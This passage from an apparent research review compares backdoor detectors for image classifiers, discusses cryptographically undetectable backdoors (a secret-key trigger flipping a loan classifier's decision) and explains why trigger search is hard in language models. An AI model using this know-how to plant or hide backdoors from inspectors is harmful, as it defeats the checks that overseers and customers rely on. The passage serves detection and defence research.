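| Warped image | 5% | 26% | 90% | 88% |
| Different trigger for each image | 5% | 44% | 76% | 84% |
| Poisoned images keep their correct labels | 5% | 0% | 30% | 76% |
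| Reduced colour depth | 1% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| None (false alarms) | 0% | 28% | 14% | 4% |

The simple patch is still fairly easy to find, but the older methods mostly miss the last two kinds of trigger. Yang and colleagues attribute many of the misses to the low poisoning rates, and found that detection improved when more of the training images were poisoned. On 40 classes from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, Neural Cleanse also wrongly flagged clean networks in 90% of runs, and MM-BD did so in 22%.

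They trace both kinds of mistake to classes that are naturally easy to recognise. The statistic for a target class depends on both the trigger and the class's own features. If another class has very strong features, its statistic can match or exceed the target's.

The linear case shows how their correction works. For inputs of length 1, the highest possible score for a class is the length of its weight vector. Suppose a normal class has a weight vector of length 5, built entirely from its own training examples. The target's vector has a part of length 3 from its own examples and a perpendicular part of length 2 from the trigger, so its total length is √(9 + 4), or about 3.6. An ordinary search flags the normal class because its highest possible score is larger. If the search may use only directions perpendicular to each class's own examples, the highest possible score falls to 0 for the normal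 class and 2 for the target, so the search flags the target.

Real features don't separate this cleanly, so Yang and colleagues penalise resemblance to the class's own features instead of forbidding it. They estimate those features from ten clean images per class, which gives up MM-BD's advantage of needing no images. The correction also helped Neural Cleanse, though its false-alarm rate on TinyImageNet was still 72%.

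MM-BD did less well in a contest to tell clean image classifiers from backdoored ones. Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025), in *No Trust Issues Here*, report that it reached about 60% accuracy. Guessing would have scored 50% if half of the networks were clean. Their extension of MM-BD, which started from the internal features of real images instead of random noise, scored 78% on the private test set, one point behind the winner. The organisers allowed one minute per network, so slower methods might have done better. Neither this report nor Yang and colleagues' comparison gives results for Model X-ray.

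*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on versions of CLIP that had been adapted to new tasks through their prompts. The search found a change with over 99% success for every class, in clean and backdoored models alike, and *CLIP-Inspector* concludes that Neural Cleanse can't use success rates to tell the two apart. Neural Cleanse forces the success rate up by design and then compares mask sizes, so this criticism is weaker than it sounds. The target class's mask was smaller in the backdoored models, averaging between about 570 and 4,900 across the four kinds, compared with about 9,900 in clean ones. But even in the clean models, the corresponding class's mask was about 7,500 smaller than those of the other classes, so a small mask alone would be a poor reason to suspect an attack.

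*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020, calls such natural weak spots "natural Trojans". Its example is a network that has learned to associate cows with grass. Simplicity bias produces this kind of shortcut, and an attacker can exploit it without having planted anything. Such shortcuts also fit the earlier finding that one fixed change can mislead a clean network on many images. An alarm from any of these detectors is therefore evidence that one class is unusually easy to reach or unusually dominant, but it does not establish whether someone intended this.

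The problem is worse when backdoors are rare. Suppose one downloaded network in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector flags 91% of backdoored networks and 11% of clean ones, which is close to MM-BD's original figures for CIFAR-10. At these rates, only about one alarm in 13 would be real. Such a detector is useful for choosing which networks to examine further, but an alarm alone is not enough reason to reject a network.

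### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All three detectors look for side effects of the usual ways of planting a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a backdoor need not have detectable side effects, provided that certain standard problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

In the paper's scenario, a customer pays a dishonest company to train a classifier with two labels. The company delivers the network but keeps a secret key, which lets it compute a small change to any input that flips the label. For example, if the network decides on loans, changing the last digits of the requested amount could get any application approved.

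There are two versions of the result, for two kinds of inspector.

The first kind can only submit inputs and see the answers. For this case, any classifier can carry a backdoor based on digital signatures, which let software check who issued a message. Roughly, the altered network checks whether an input contains a valid signature and changes its answer only if it does. Producing a valid signature requires a secret key, although anyone can run the check. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored network differs from the original.

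The theorem applies directly to Model X-ray, which uses only predicted labels. Its 20 maps contain 200,000 points, which would almost certainly all have the same labels with and without the backdoor. The theorem doesn't cover Neural Cleanse or MM-BD, which use the weights to compute gradients. But it gives no reason to expect them to succeed, since each input needs its own change to trigger the backdoor and there is no common pattern to find.

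The second kind of inspector can see the architecture, the weights and even the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors for this case too, but only for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and ReLU networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used at the start. The tampered numbers look random to any efficient test. Every statistic that an inspector could feasibly calculate, including the largest margin of each class, must therefore behave almost identically for clean and backdoored models. A statistic that separated them would also give a way to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

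Every input to such a network lies close to the label boundary, so all its input margins are tiny, yet no efficient search will find the nearby point with the other label. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a network like this could be indistinguishable from one whose labels stay the same under all small input changes. A failed search for a nearby label change therefore doesn't prove that the input margin is large.

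The result shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. It doesn't guarantee this for backdoors planted by poisoning training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning usually leaves traces. The stronger version has not been proved for deep networks trained in the usual way, and the researchers leave open whether it holds for other popular training methods. "Undetectable" also means only that no efficient procedure can find the backdoor, so an inspector with unlimited computing time could still succeed.

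The result also does not rule out protecting against a backdoor without detecting it. A customer could demand proof that training followed the agreed procedure, including proof that the random numbers were generated honestly. This works when the company supplies only computing power, but is much harder to arrange when it also supplies the expertise. The customer could also add random noise to each input before classifying it, which can mask the secret change if the customer knows roughly how large that change can be. Further training by the customer is less reliable, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

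### Triggers in language models

Researchers have also worked backwards from a model to its trigger in text, with more difficulty. The programme that Reese and colleagues describe compared two main approaches across images, text and other kinds of data. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model on any input. It is fast, and did best on small models when the inspectors had other models for reference, but the traces became statistically insignificant in large models. Trigger inversion, which includes Neural Cleanse, searches for an input that brings out the planted behaviour. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

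They are much more pessimistic about today's large language models, for which they consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. One reason is the number of possible triggers, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences. Another is that a trigger may be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, with no fixed wording to recover.

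The image detectors also rely on properties that text lacks. Neural Cleanse uses gradients to change a patch gradually, but tokens can't change gradually, so the gradient may lead to a vector that corresponds to no token. Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect MM-BD to have the same problem and suggest replacing gradients with a search that tries and recombines candidates.

Even the results of a perfect search would be hard to interpret. Neural Cleanse flags a short change that redirects almost every input, but a language model is supposed to respond to such changes. Adding "answer in French", for example, redirects nearly every answer. A large output margin isn't suspicious either, because a model can assign almost all the probability to one next word in the middle of a common phrase. An inspector would first have to decide which behaviour counts as harmful, and then look for short texts that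 trigger it even though their meaning shouldn't.

Trigger inversion for text works mainly with output probabilities, and weight analysis works with the weights, so neither involves a boundary in the sense of the image studies. Reese and colleagues also cover linear probes, which look for a planted behaviour in a model's internal activations. The best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits instead worked from generated text. A trigger that appeared often enough in the training examples might turn up in such text without any search through possible inputs.
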